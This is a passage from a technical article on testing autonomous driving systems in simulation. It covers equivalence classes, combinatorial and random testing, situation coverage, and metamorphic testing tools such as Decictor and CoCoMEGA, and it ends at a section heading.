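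Fixed bands avoid this problem. Let κ(s) be the list of labels for scenario s, such as "clear weather, high grip". Two scenarios are equivalent when their labels match:

$$s \sim t \iff \kappa(s)=\kappa(t)$$

In equivalence partitioning, the tester uses the specification to divide the possible values of each input into classes, then tests one or a few members of each class. If the operational design domain ends at 60 km/h, speeds up to 60 form one class and higher speeds another. Testers often add the limit itself and a value on either side of it, here 59, 60 and 61 km/h. Of these, only the test at 60 exposes the common mistake of writing "less than 60" instead of "at most 60".

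### Classes for weather, surface, objects and events

A tester might divide the pedestrian scenario like this:

| Aspect | Classes |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear; rain; fog |
| Grip (friction coefficient) | High, 0.6 or more; medium, from 0.4 to just below 0.6; low, below 0.4 |
| Object | Adult on foot; child on foot; cyclist |
| Event after entering the lane | Keeps going; stops; turns back |

Specifications rarely settle all of these boundaries. A domain that includes "dry or wet roads" gives no friction values, so the tester must choose them. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, divided friction and seven weather fields in CARLA into six bins each. These bins are convenient for counting, but a system's behaviour does not necessarily change at the boundaries between them.

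Events are harder to divide because they unfold over time. *Automated generation of test scenarios for autonomous vehicle safety*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a method that replaces continuous values with states, such as "steady acceleration". A program then explores the possible sequences of states and returns a minimal set of abstract scenarios. According to CEA-List, this set covers every real-life scenario that can follow from the starting situation. That can be true only for what the method's model represents, and the developers refine the model when simulations differ from it.

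Another approach describes traffic by its arrangement around the ego vehicle. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta place a three-by-three grid over the road, centered on the ego vehicle. An abstract scenario requires two other cars to reach one arrangement of cells and later another. For example, one car may start ahead on the left and the other alongside on the right, and both must end up in front. Of the 4,096 possible abstract scenarios, the researchers selected 144. For each, they used a model checker, which searches a formal model for a sequence of steps with a given property, to find how the cars could reach the two arrangements in order.

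Classes can also come from yes-or-no features. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) vary whether a car at a T-junction turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian is crossing. These three features give eight classes, so a single recorded drive covers 12.5% of them. In general, n independent features give 2ⁿ classes, so 20 features would give more than a million. Schallau and colleagues arrange the features in a tree to exclude impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a one-lane road.

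### Combining the classes

In the classification-tree method, which dates from 1993, the tester draws each aspect as a branch with its classes underneath. Each test takes one class from every aspect. The tree can also include distinctions that matter only for one class, such as whether a cyclist has lights.

Four aspects with three classes each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Three tests would be enough to include every class once, but they could easily leave out fog on a low-grip road. Pairwise testing is a compromise in which every class of one aspect appears at least once with every class of each other aspect. For the pedestrian scenario, this takes nine tests:

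| Test | Weather | Grip | Object | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | High | Adult | Keeps going |
| 2 | Clear | Medium | Child | Stops |
| 3 | Clear | Low | Cyclist | Turns back |
| 4 | Rain | High | Child | Turns back |
| 5 | Rain | Medium | Cyclist | Keeps going |
| 6 | Rain | Low | Adult | Stops |
| 7 | Fog | High | Cyclist | Stops |
| 8 | Fog | Medium | Adult | Turns back |
| 9 | Fog | Low | Child | Keeps going |

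There are 54 pairs of classes and each test contains six, so the nine tests cover every pair exactly once. However, they cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. This suite will miss a failure that occurs only for an adult in fog on a low-grip road.

Combinatorial testing covers all combinations of values for any k parameters, where k is the strength of the suite. Pairwise testing, the simplest common form, uses k = 2. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, explains that combinatorial testing rests on the premise that failures usually depend on interactions among relatively few parameters, so a tester can leave out most of the larger combinations.

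Even so, the number of tests grows quickly at higher strengths. Wotawa describes tests of an automatic emergency braking system based on the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The model had 39 parameters and 42 constraints to exclude invalid combinations. Covering all pairs took 993 tests, whereas covering all triples would have taken 34,634. The simulations produced 17 crashes, so combinatorial testing can find dangerous cases, but without a random suite of the same size for comparison, it is unclear how much the systematic combinations helped.

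### Mutation within a class and across its boundary

A row of the pairwise table is not yet a runnable scenario, because "rain" and "medium grip" have no exact values. Mutation can supply them. The original pedestrian seed belongs to test 1, with clear weather, a friction coefficient of 0.8 and an adult who keeps walking. An operator m can draw other members of the class by varying the friction between 0.6 and 0.9, the adult's height or the walking speed. The tester keeps the result only if its labels have not changed:

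$$\kappa(m(s,\theta))=\kappa(s)$$

To test a boundary, the operator changes exactly one label. For example, it might lower the friction from 0.61 to 0.59 and keep everything else fixed. Wotawa reports a larger change of this kind in the emergency braking tests, where test 70 ended in a crash on a wet road but not on a dry one. For that scenario at least, dry and wet roads belong in different classes.

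A scenario can also leave its intended class during the run. Goyal and colleagues turned each of their 144 abstract scenarios into 12 concrete ones, using four weather settings and three starting positions for the other cars. They ran all 1,728 concrete scenarios on each of four learned driving systems. With Interfuser, the intended traffic sequence occurred in only 816 of the 1,728 runs. The other cars followed speeds and distances set in advance, so they reached the wrong cells of the grid when the ego vehicle drove faster or slower than the model assumed.

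Counting the input files would have greatly overstated the coverage, so Goyal and colleagues checked the record of each run and counted it only if the sequence had occurred. The classifiers of Schallau and colleagues can serve the same purpose because they also assign classes from recorded behaviour.

### The uniformity assumption

Testing one member of a class is enough only if all members pass or fail together. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, call this the uniformity hypothesis. For a class C, it states that

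$$\text{fail}(s)=\text{fail}(t)\quad\text{for all } s,t\in C$$

where fail(s) is 1 if the system fails in scenario s and 0 otherwise. Two members with different results are enough to refute it, but no number of passing tests proves it unless the class is small enough to run in full.

*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* describes the ideal partition, in which the inputs in each class either all pass or all fail. One test per class would then find every failing class. But a tester would need to know which inputs fail to draw this partition, and testing is largely meant to find that out.

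A reasonable division can still put passing and failing cases in the same class, as the medium-grip class shows. Suppose a system takes half a second to start braking. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 6.9 m in that time and has about 18 m left to stop. By the stopping-distance formula, it needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.54, so the system passes at 0.58 and fails at 0.50, although both values are in the class. A system that starts braking after 0.3 seconds passes from about 0.47 upwards. At 40 km/h, even the slower system passes throughout the class. The tester's class boundaries don't move with the failure threshold, which depends on the system and the speed.

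Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that a speed that represents its class well on a straight road may be a poor choice for a sharp bend. They tested the effect on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Experts divided each continuous parameter into three ranges and chose one value to represent each range. The researchers then made 50 faulty versions of the software and counted how many each test suite detected.

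Suites of 80 pairwise scenarios detected significantly more faulty versions when they drew new values from within the ranges than when they reused the experts' values (p < 0.005, large effect). Another suite, which drew values from each parameter's full range, needed only 30 scenarios to do about as well as the experts' 80. Birkemeyer and colleagues also found that the experts' classes did not produce equivalent behaviour in all scenarios. The study tested only one cruise control, so the results may not hold for complete driving systems, but they are a good reason to vary the values inside a class.

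Uniformity is harder to defend for learned components. In hand-written software, a programmer often turns a sentence of the specification into a condition in the code, such as "if the speed is above 60", and inputs on the same side of the condition then tend to follow the same path. A trained network has no explicit condition for fog or children, and its errors may depend on details that are not in the specification. For example, Transfuser failed to detect red objects in the ScenarioFuzz tests, so for that system the class "adult on foot" could split by coat colour.

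The experiments by Goyal and colleagues show how much results can vary within such a class. They started the other cars level with the ego vehicle, 4 m behind it or 4 m ahead. A shift of about one car length would hardly count as a new situation in a specification. The table gives the number of runs in which the ego vehicle hit a car in front, out of 576 for each system and position.

| Other cars start | Interfuser | TCP | TF++ WP Ensemble | LAV |
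|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m behind | 160 | 15 | 195 | 77 |
| Level | 55 | 4 | 14 | 92 |
| 4 m ahead | 38 | 0 | 19 | 53 |

Interfuser crashed in 28% of runs when the other cars started behind it and in 7% when they started ahead. Goyal and colleagues explain that cars starting further back cut in closer to Interfuser. The difference remains large among runs that produced the intended traffic sequence, so runs that departed from that sequence don't fully explain it. LAV crashed most often when the other cars started level with it, so a class that is nearly uniform for one system may be far from uniform for another.

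Weather affected Interfuser less overall, with 69 crashes at clear noon and 62 in rain at night. Yet in one traffic sequence, it crashed in only one of the four weather settings, rain at night. In CARLA, these settings change only the camera images, not the cars' physics, so the different outcome probably came from perception, unless repeated runs of the same scenario also vary.

Some failures occupy such a small part of a class that one test will almost certainly miss them. In the DriveFuzz tests, for example, a car hit one obstacle only within a 66 cm range of positions. If the class ran from 10 to 20 m, a test at a random distance would have a 6.6% chance of finding the failure. The tester would need 44 such tests for a 95% chance.

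### Partition testing against random testing

Once classes are not uniform, it is less obvious that dividing scenarios into classes helps at all. The natural comparison is random testing, which ignores the classes and draws from the whole set. Researchers usually compare the two by the probability of detecting at least one failure. If a share θ of all scenarios fails, n random tests detect a failure with probability

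$$P_r=1-(1-\theta)^n$$

because (1 − θ)ⁿ is the probability that all n tests pass. In partition testing, the tester draws nᵢ tests from class i, where a share θᵢ of the scenarios fails. With k classes, the probability is

$$P_p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Both formulas assume that tests are independent and that the same scenario can come up twice, which is known as drawing with replacement.

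Take 1,000 scenarios, of which 10 fail, and a budget of two tests. The result of partition testing depends on where the failures lie:

| Method | Division of the scenarios | Chance of detecting a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two random tests | None | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 |
| One test per class | All 10 failures in a class of 20 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| One test per class | All 10 failures in a class of 990 | 10/990 = 0.0101 |

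In the good case, the tester has isolated a small group in which half the scenarios fail, and partition testing is about 25 times as likely as random testing to find a failure. In the bad case, one of the two tests goes to a class of 10 harmless scenarios and can't find a failure. The other is hardly better than a single random test, so partition testing is only about half as likely as random testing to find a failure.

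Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing by simulation in 1984. Ntafos (2001) writes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that the early studies found partition testing not significantly more effective than random testing. This was surprising, because partition testing had a good reputation and takes more work. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, strengthened the negative results and worked out when partitioning should do well. Partitioning is more valuable when the classes are narrow, when testers base them on expected failures and when failures are reasonably likely. The class of 20 is such a case.

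In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng analysed mathematically when each method is better. If every class has the same failure rate, partition and random testing are equally good. For example, with two classes of 500 inputs and five failures in each, one test per class has a 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 chance of finding a failure, the same as two random tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) ext​ends this analysis. It describes partition testing's worst case more generally and shows when partition testing is still as good as random testing.

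Allocating tests in proportion to the size of each class is one safeguard. Partition testing then never does worse than the same number of random tests, wherever the failures lie. With classes of 20 and 980, the small class gets one test and the large one gets 49. If the failures are in the small class, the chance of detection is 0.5, compared with 0.395 for 50 random tests. If they are in the large class, the two methods perform almost identically. This allocation can require many tests, though, because even a tiny class needs one and the larger classes then need proportionally more.

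Theorists assume drawing with replacement because it makes the mathematics easier, as Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) note, although nobody would deliberately run the same scenario twice. The assumption hardly matters in the example, where two random scenarios detect a failure with probability 0.0199 with replacement and 0.01991 without. Leung and colleagues also proposed measuring the expected number of distinct failures. This suits scenario testing better in one respect, because a developer who has already found one crash still wants to find the next.

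The comparison also changes when the classes are uniform but the tester doesn't know which ones fail. Suppose there are two classes of 500, and each has an independent 1% chance that every case in it fails. One test per class finds a failure with probability 0.0199. Two random tests find one with probability 0.015, because half the time they fall in the same class and the second adds nothing. Spreading tests across classes therefore has some value even when nobody suspects a particular weakness, as long as the classes are close to uniform.

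Random testing also wastes tests if most of the parameter space is irrelevant. Wotawa reports 106 random tests of an emergency braking system. In more than 60 of them, the car never came close enough to a collision to activate the system. Dividing scenarios into those that activate the system and those that do not would have let the tester use nearly all the tests on scenarios where a failure was possible. Hamlet and Taylor recommend this kind of partition, which requires some knowledge of how the system works.

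### Situation coverage in two simulators

The theory does not establish whether classes drawn from a driving specification are good enough to beat random testing. Two experiments from the University of York examined this by comparing random test generation with generation based on situation coverage, the share of the defined situation classes that a test suite has exercised. Both counted the planted faults that each method revealed.

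Hawkins and Alexander used a simple simulator with straight roads, junctions, parked cars and moving traffic. The simulated car had to find a target without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They classified each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the previous junction to the target. Each distance had six levels, giving 216 classes. The coverage-based method generated 20,000 random maps and ran a map only if its class was still empty. The random method had the same computing time and ran every map it generated.

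| Result | Coverage-based | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Classes covered | About 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |

The random method ran 218 maps on average. If all 216 classes had been equally likely, that many maps would have covered about 64% of them, so the generator clearly produced some kinds of map more often than others. It still found every fault. In further runs, the share of classes covered explained only about 17% of the variation in how often tests found a fault.

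Much of the small advantage of the coverage-based maps may have come from longer journeys. These maps tended to put the target further away, which gave the car more chances to overtake. The two faults that affected only overtaking showed the largest gains, at 16 percentage points each. A random generator set to produce longer routes might have done about as well.

Hawkins and Alexander attribute the weak result partly to the faults. They had planted 20 but used only seven that were easy to trigger, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault. Such accidents were also sometimes counted as detections of a planted fault that hadn't caused them. They expect coverage to help more with mature systems, where the remaining faults need unusual combinations of conditions. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

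Tahir and Alexander moved the comparison to CARLA, with a camera-based car meeting one other vehicle at a T-junction. They defined 12 situations by where the two vehicles came from and were going, and combined them with the eight environmental fields. With six bins in each field, there were more than 20 million combinations. The tool counted how often it had used each bin and each junction situation and favoured those it had used least, without trying to cover every combination.

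The researchers used each method for 100 runs without a planted fault and 100 runs with each of three faults in the car's detection and braking logic. They took the number of extra crashes in the runs with a fault as the number of times that fault had been triggered.

| Planted fault | Extra crashes, random | Extra crashes, coverage-based |
|---|---|---|
| The car ignores detections below 95% confidence | 39 | 28 |
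| The car reacts only to vehicles at the exact centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| The car brakes only when the other vehicle is extremely close | 10 | 7 |

Without planted faults, both methods produced 30 crashes. Random generation triggered each fault somewhat more often, but with 100 runs the differences could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander conclude that the methods reveal faults about equally well.

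The researchers argue that coverage has a different benefit: it shows where the system is weak. Random generation tested some junction situations so rarely that their 100% crash rates came from very few runs. The coverage-based runs were spread more evenly across situations, so the researchers consider their crash rates more reliable. Even then, 100 runs over 12 situations leave only about eight for each. If three of eight runs end in a crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 76%.

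The environmental results support their argument better, because each field had only six bins, with about 17 runs in each. Crashes became more frequent as standing water increased, with or without planted faults, but lower friction made little difference. Tahir and Alexander attribute the effect of the water to noise in the camera images, which made the detector miss the other vehicle. A developer could follow this up by testing the detector on wet roads, whereas the total of 30 crashes alone would not show where to start.

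## Equivalence as the same required behaviour

Classes drawn from the specification group scenarios by their conditions, such as rain or medium grip. A tester can also group scenarios by how the car ought to drive. Let R(s) be the set of all acceptable ways to drive scenario s. Two scenarios are then equivalent when these sets match:

$$s \sim t \iff R(s)=R(t)$$

This definition gives an equivalence relation because it rests on equality. It depends on the driving task, not on the system under test. Changing the pedestrian's coat in the seed scenario from blue to red leaves the acceptable ways to drive the same, so the two scenarios are equivalent. Transfuser, which failed to detect red objects, might stop for the pedestrian in blue and hit the one in red. Under this definition, the different results indicate a fault in Transfuser, not a badly defined equivalence class.

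Testers can often judge whether a particular change should affect R(s), even though nobody can write R(s) down in full, since that would mean solving the oracle problem. For example, they may not know exactly where the car should stop for the pedestrian, but they can be confident that the colour of the pedestrian's coat shouldn't matter.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation turns such a judgement into a test. Its input relation describes how two scenarios differ, and its output relation describes how the behaviour in the two runs should compare. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write this as an implication:

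$$ir(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow or(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

Here x₁ is the seed scenario, x₂ is the mutated scenario, and f gives the system's behaviour in each. The standard example is a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that the program returns the same value for x and x + 2π. If the values differ, the program has a fault, although the tester may not know which value is wrong.

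The arrow matters because a relation should apply only to pairs that differ in the stated way. The earlier *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) joined the two parts with "and". Under a literal reading, any two unrelated scenarios would violate that version of the relation.

The 2024 paper uses three kinds of output relation. Let b be some measure of behaviour in the seed run, such as speed, and b′ the same measure in the mutated run:

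| Output relation | The pair passes when |
|---|---|
| Invariance | b′ differs from b by at most a tolerance φ |
| Decrease | b′ ≤ (1 − θ)b |
| Increase | b′ ≥ (1 + θ)b |

Yousefizadeh and colleagues allowed the steering angle to change by one degree when testing for invariance, and required the speed to fall by at least 20% when testing for a decrease. The steering check in *DeepTest* was also an invariance relation, with a tolerance that depended on the network's ordinary error.

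Only invariance relations describe equivalent scenarios. A relation with a direction links two scenarios that call for different behaviour, and the same change can be of both kinds. When the weather turns from sunny to rainy, one relation in the 2024 paper expects the car to slow down and another expects its steering to stay the same. A tester therefore has to name the output for which two scenarios are equivalent. For the pedestrian seed, reasonable expectations might be:

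| Change | Speed on the approach | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| The coat is red instead of blue | Same | Same |
| Day becomes night | Lower | Same |
| Clear weather becomes rain | Lower | Same |
| Another pedestrian appears at the roadside | Lower | Same |

### Grip and the required speed

A change of road surface shows why testers need relations with a direction. With a half-second braking delay, the car in the pedestrian seed stops almost 6 m short of the pedestrian on the dry road. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, it needs 26.6 m to stop, 6.9 m before the brakes take effect and 19.7 m afterwards. The pedestrian is 25 m away, so the car reaches the pedestrian's line at about 14 km/h.

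The last column of the table gives the highest speed from which the same system could stop within 25 m.

| Friction | Braking distance from 50 km/h | With half a second's delay | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 m | 19.2 m | 58.6 km/h |
| 0.5 | 19.7 m | 26.6 m | 48.2 km/h |
| 0.3 | 32.8 m | 39.7 m | 38.7 km/h |

Driving at 50 km/h is therefore acceptable on the dry road but not on the other two, at least where a pedestrian might step out at this distance. On the wet road, an invariance relation for speed would pass a car that kept to 50 km/h and hit the pedestrian, and fail one that slowed to 40 km/h and stopped.

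"The car should slow down" is the right relation, but it shouldn't specify a fixed percentage, because the reduction needed depends on friction. At a coefficient of 0.5, a 4% reduction would be enough, so a 20% reduction, to 40 km/h, is far more than the car needs. At 0.3, 20% is slightly too little. If the tester knows the friction coefficient, it is better to calculate the required speed and check it directly.

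Whether the wet and dry scenarios are equivalent also depends on how precisely the tester describes the behaviour. If the car only has to stop before reaching the pedestrian, the required behaviour is the same on both roads. If the requirement includes the approach speed or the moment of braking, even a small change in friction alters it. For example, lowering the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.78 adds about 0.3 m to the braking distance, which strictly makes it a different scenario, though few testers would want to treat it as one.

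CARLA's weather settings don't affect grip, so a tester who expects the car to slow down in simulated rain must have a reason other than reduced grip, such as poorer visibility or the caution a driver should show on a real wet road.

### How *Decictor* preserves the best path

Physics determines how a change in grip should affect the car's speed. No such formula exists for an added vehicle or traffic cone, so a tester needs another way to find changes that leave the required behaviour unchanged. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) focuses on one aspect of behaviour, the path the car takes. The paper's tool, also called Decictor, adds objects that should not affect the best path and checks whether the driving system still follows it.

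The seed is a scenario in which the researchers have confirmed by hand that the car takes the best path. To add a vehicle, Decictor builds its route in steps of two seconds:

1. It chooses a starting point where the new vehicle doesn't collide with anything.
2. From limits on the vehicle's speed and steering, it calculates the area the vehicle could reach during the next step.
3. It removes the part of that area that the ego vehicle passes through during the same two seconds on its best path. It also removes the parts that other road users pass through.
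4. It picks a random point in the remaining area and repeats the process from there. If no area remains, it abandons the vehicle.

Cheng and colleagues call the area left after the third step "non-invasive". At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle covers almost 28 m in two seconds, so the new vehicle must stay out of that stretch of its path for those two seconds, but may cross it later. Excluding other road users matters because a van forced to swerve might end up in the ego vehicle's way.

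Decictor can also remove or replace objects, but only those it added itself, so everything in the original seed stays. If the best path in the seed goes round a parked car, removing the car would make a straight path better, and the tester could no longer use the old path for comparison. Removing added objects is useful because a tool that only adds objects eventually blocks the road.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is cautious but doesn't guarantee that the best path stays best. A longer time step makes it more cautious, because the new vehicle has to keep clear of a longer stretch of the ego vehicle's path. In their preliminary tests, a longer time step made more of the changes valid, but fewer revealed a poor decision because the added vehicles interacted less with the ego vehicle.

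### Comparing two paths

Decictor discards any run that ends in a collision or another task failure, because existing tools already find such failures. If the car completes its task, Decictor compares the car's path with the path in the seed.

Two good drives along the same road never match exactly, so the tool divides the map into squares 2 m wide and notes which ones the car entered. If C is the set of squares for the seed and C′ the set for the mutated scenario, the paths count as consistent when

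$$\frac{|C\cap C'|}{|C\cup C'|}>0.6$$

The top of the fraction counts the squares that both paths share, and the bottom counts all squares that either path enters. Take a seed path of 40 squares and a mutated path of 42:

| Shared squares | Squares in either path | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 + 42 − 30 = 52 | 0.58 | Flagged |
| 32 | 40 + 42 − 32 = 50 | 0.64 | Consistent |

Two more shared squares, or about 4 m of road, would change the result. Any threshold produces such borderline cases, and a person needs to check them.

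The measure also allows longer detours on longer routes. Two paths of equal length pass if they share more than three quarters of their squares. If each path has 40 squares, roughly 80 m of straight road, the car can spend about 18 m away from the seed path, and with 400 squares it can spend almost 200 m away.

Only the overlap determines whether a completed run counts as a poor decision, so timing plays no part. If the car brakes hard for a harmless cone, waits and then drives on along the same path, the overlap is perfect. Decictor uses heading, speed and acceleration only to guide its search. It keeps the four scenarios in which these and the path differ most from the seed, then mutates them further.

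### Poor decisions found in Apollo

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on six seed scenarios, including a left turn, a right turn, a U-turn and a drive along one lane. They ran each method for four hours per seed and repeated this ten times. The simulator gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings, so any poor decision came from a stage after perception.

To check whether a change was valid, the researchers replayed the original path in the mutated scenario and tested whether the car could still complete its task. They reviewed the flagged cases by hand and confirmed a case only if every author agreed that the new path was worse. The counts in the table are averaged over the ten repeats and summed over the six seeds.

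| Method | Valid changes | Flagged cases | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 97.9% | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Decictor's mutations with random selection | 97.1% | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Random changes | 70.8% | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| scenoRITA | 95.5% | 9.0 | 3.6 |

The mutation rules and the search each roughly doubled the number of flagged cases. The authors confirmed about 60% of these cases in each of the top three rows. So the search found more poor decisions, but its individual reports were no more trustworthy.

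The result for scenoRITA shows that a high share of mutations can be valid and still make poor tests. Its mutations covered a wider area of road, and many were too far away to affect the car. A cone two streets away would almost always leave the best path intact, but it would test nothing. A useful equivalent scenario changes something the system might wrongly react to.

"Valid" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment, because the replay shows only that the car can still drive the original path, not that the path is still the best choice. If cones stand close to both sides of the lane, a careful driver might reasonably prefer the empty lane next to it. This may explain some of the 25 or so flagged cases that the authors did not confirm. They confirmed every case for the drive along one lane, but only 1.1 of 5.8 for the sixth seed. The confirmed count is conservative because the judges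 had to be unanimous, although they had also built the tool.

Most of the poor decisions involved stationary objects. In 29% of cases, Apollo overestimated how much an obstacle at the edge of the lane affected it, and in 28% it misjudged the space between parallel obstacles. In one example, Decictor placed two obstacles near the exit of a junction. The car was 2.1 m wide, the lane was 3.5 m wide, and the original path was still clear. But Apollo treated the lane as impassable and took a worse path from the neighbouring lane, a mistake that a collision check would have missed.

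### Searching for violations with CoCoMEGA

Decictor tests one relation, for one kind of behaviour. CoCoMEGA, the tool in the 2024 paper by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, uses 13 relations taken from earlier research. Five require the car to slow down, for example when night falls or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Two require the steering to stay the same in fog or rain. The other six apply to a car avoiding an obstacle, and require its steering to stay the same when the tester changes features such as the obstacle's size or speed.

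The tool has to find a seed and a change that together produce a large violation. It uses cooperative co-evolution, which keeps separate populations of seeds and changes and improves both at once. A change can combine several edits, such as adding a pedestrian and turning the weather to rain, as long as they share the same expected result. The tool runs seeds and changes in pairs, and scores each seed and each change by the worst violation it produced with any partner. The best seeds and changes survive, and recombination and mutation produce the next generation.

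If the car stops for a pedestrian in only one run of a pair, similar moments soon occur at different times in the two runs, so their speeds can't be compared directly. To score the pair, CoCoMEGA therefore uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings to line up similar moments. It then averages the violation over the period when the relation should apply, such as while the pedestrian is close. If the relation requires a 20% reduction in speed and the car drives at 10 m/s in the seed, it should drive at 8 m/s in the mutated run. If it drives at 9 m/s instead, the violation at that moment is 1.

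The alignment can distort the result because it minimizes the differences in speed between the two runs. A car that slows down in both runs, but two seconds earlier in the mutated one, may appear not to have slowed any more than in the original. CoCoMEGA limits how far the alignment can shift the recordings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested InterFuser in CARLA, with 200 simulations per run and ten runs per method. They counted violations as distinct only if the scenarios were sufficiently different. With moderate thresholds for severity and difference, and for the relations that expect the car to slow down, the average run found:

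| Method | Distinct violations |
|---|---|
| CoCoMEGA | 3.8 |
| Random search | 2.1 |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 1.8 |

Across all thresholds, CoCoMEGA found 87% more distinct violations than random search and 83% more than the standard algorithm. When the researchers counted mild violations but required very different scenarios, the simpler methods sometimes found more. CoCoMEGA's advantage is therefore mainly in finding severe violations.

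No method found a violation of the two relations about steering in fog and rain. The researchers suggest that InterFuser handles changes in the weather well. InterFuser also had similar crash totals at clear noon and in rain at night in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, which agrees with this suggestion. But the two relations concern only steering, so a car could satisfy both and still notice a pedestrian in fog too late to brake.

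Three safety engineers then watched videos of the 50 most severe violations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave average ratings of 4.5, 4.1 and 4.5 to the claim that the cases involved a safety risk. This is good evidence that the worst violations matter, but not that typical ones do. The engineers saw no milder violations, and no pairs that satisfied the relations, for comparison.

### Comparing two versions with CoCoMagic

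Developers retrain driving systems often, and a violation alone doesn't show whether the latest update caused it. CoCoMagic, the tool in the 2025 paper, extends CoCoMEGA to compare two versions. It runs each pair of scenarios on both and calculates

$$Diff=\left|\max(E_{new},0)-\max(E_{old},0)\right|$$

where E is the size of the violation. A negative E means that the version satisfied the relation with room to spare, so the formula treats it as zero. Suppose the old version satisfies the 20% rule at night, and the new one slows from 10 m/s to only 9.5 m/s. The new version's violation is 1.5, and so is the difference. If both versions slow to 9.5 m/s, the difference is zero.

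The search therefore ignores faults that the two versions share equally, however serious they are. It also treats improvements and deteriorations alike because the formula takes the absolute value. This suits a developer who wants to know what an update changed, but the new version still needs to be tested separately.

A search for large differences can easily drift towards strange traffic that no car will ever meet. Yousefizadeh and colleagues discourage this with a penalty. They first drove InterFuser through four simulated towns in eight kinds of weather and recorded about 800 scenarios. If a new test is further than a set distance d₀ from all of them, the tool reduces its score:

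$$score=\frac{\text{original score}}{e^{c(d-d_0)}}$$

Here d is the distance to the nearest recorded scenario. The researchers set c to 6.66, so exceeding the limit by 0.1 roughly halves the score, and exceeding it by 0.5 divides the score by about 28.

"Realistic" here means similar to earlier simulated drives, not to recordings from real roads. The distance is measured from whichever scenario, seed or mutated, is closer to a recorded simulated drive, so an unusual mutated scenario can avoid the penalty if its seed is ordinary. The limit keeps the seed plausible more reliably than it does the mutation.

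The researchers retrained InterFuser on newly collected data and compared it with the original. They used 11 of the 13 relations, leaving out the two about steering in fog and rain. Each method had ten runs of 500 simulations. For the relations that expect a lower speed, the average difference between the versions was 1.55 with CoCoMagic, 1.11 with random search and 1.01 with a standard genetic algorithm. The largest differences were 3.80 with CoCoMagic and about 2.35 with random search. As with CoCoMEGA, the advantage disappeared when the researchers required very different scenarios and accepted smaller differences between the versions. The standard algorithm then found more such scenarios.

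The same scenario doesn't always produce the same run in a simulator. If the violation exceeded 0.2, CoCoMagic repeated the test twice and took the median of the three results. Testers can also measure this variation beforehand by running the unchanged seed several times. If the stopping point varies by half a metre, a tolerance of 20 cm would produce violations even between identical scenarios.

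The tool also fits short if-then rules to the results to find patterns in the differences. In one rule, the updated system did moderately better when there were obstacles directly ahead or to the right and vehicles on the left moving at fairly steady speeds. This rule applied to only 5.74% of the differences, but it gives developers a starting point.

### Small differences that add up

Requiring exactly equal behaviour would give proper equivalence classes, but every tool described here allows a tolerance. "Close enough" is not transitive, as moving the pedestrian a metre at a time showed.

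Small changes in behaviour add up in the same way. Suppose a tester adds fog to the pedestrian seed in small steps and accepts any change of up to 1 m in the stopping point as "the same behaviour". Each step delays the system's braking by 0.05 seconds, which at 50 km/h moves the stopping point 0.7 m closer to the pedestrian.

| Fog steps added | Distance left when the car stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 m |
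| 4 | 3.0 m |
| 8 | 0.2 m |
| 9 | None: the car reaches the pedestrian's line at about 10 km/h |

Every scenario passes when the tester compares it with the one before, yet the first ends in a comfortable stop and the last in a collision. If each of n steps may change the behaviour by up to φ, the total change can reach nφ. The requirement has also changed, because in thick fog the car should have been driving more slowly before the pedestrian appeared.

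Comparing every mutated scenario with the original seed limits this drift. In the fog example, the second step already moves the stopping point by 1.4 m, so the tester would notice it. Decictor may mutate a scenario many times, but it always compares the new path with the one in the seed, and it uses the seed's best path to calculate where new vehicles may go.

This still doesn't create an equivalence class. For example, suppose a seed path covers 40 squares, and two mutated paths of the same length each share 32 squares with it. Both pass, with an overlap of 32/48, or 0.67. If one leaves the seed path near the start and the other near the end, they share only 24 squares with each other. Their overlap is then 24/56, or 0.43, and they would fail a direct comparison. A tester can conclude only that each path is close to the seed path.

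### Relations that are wrong

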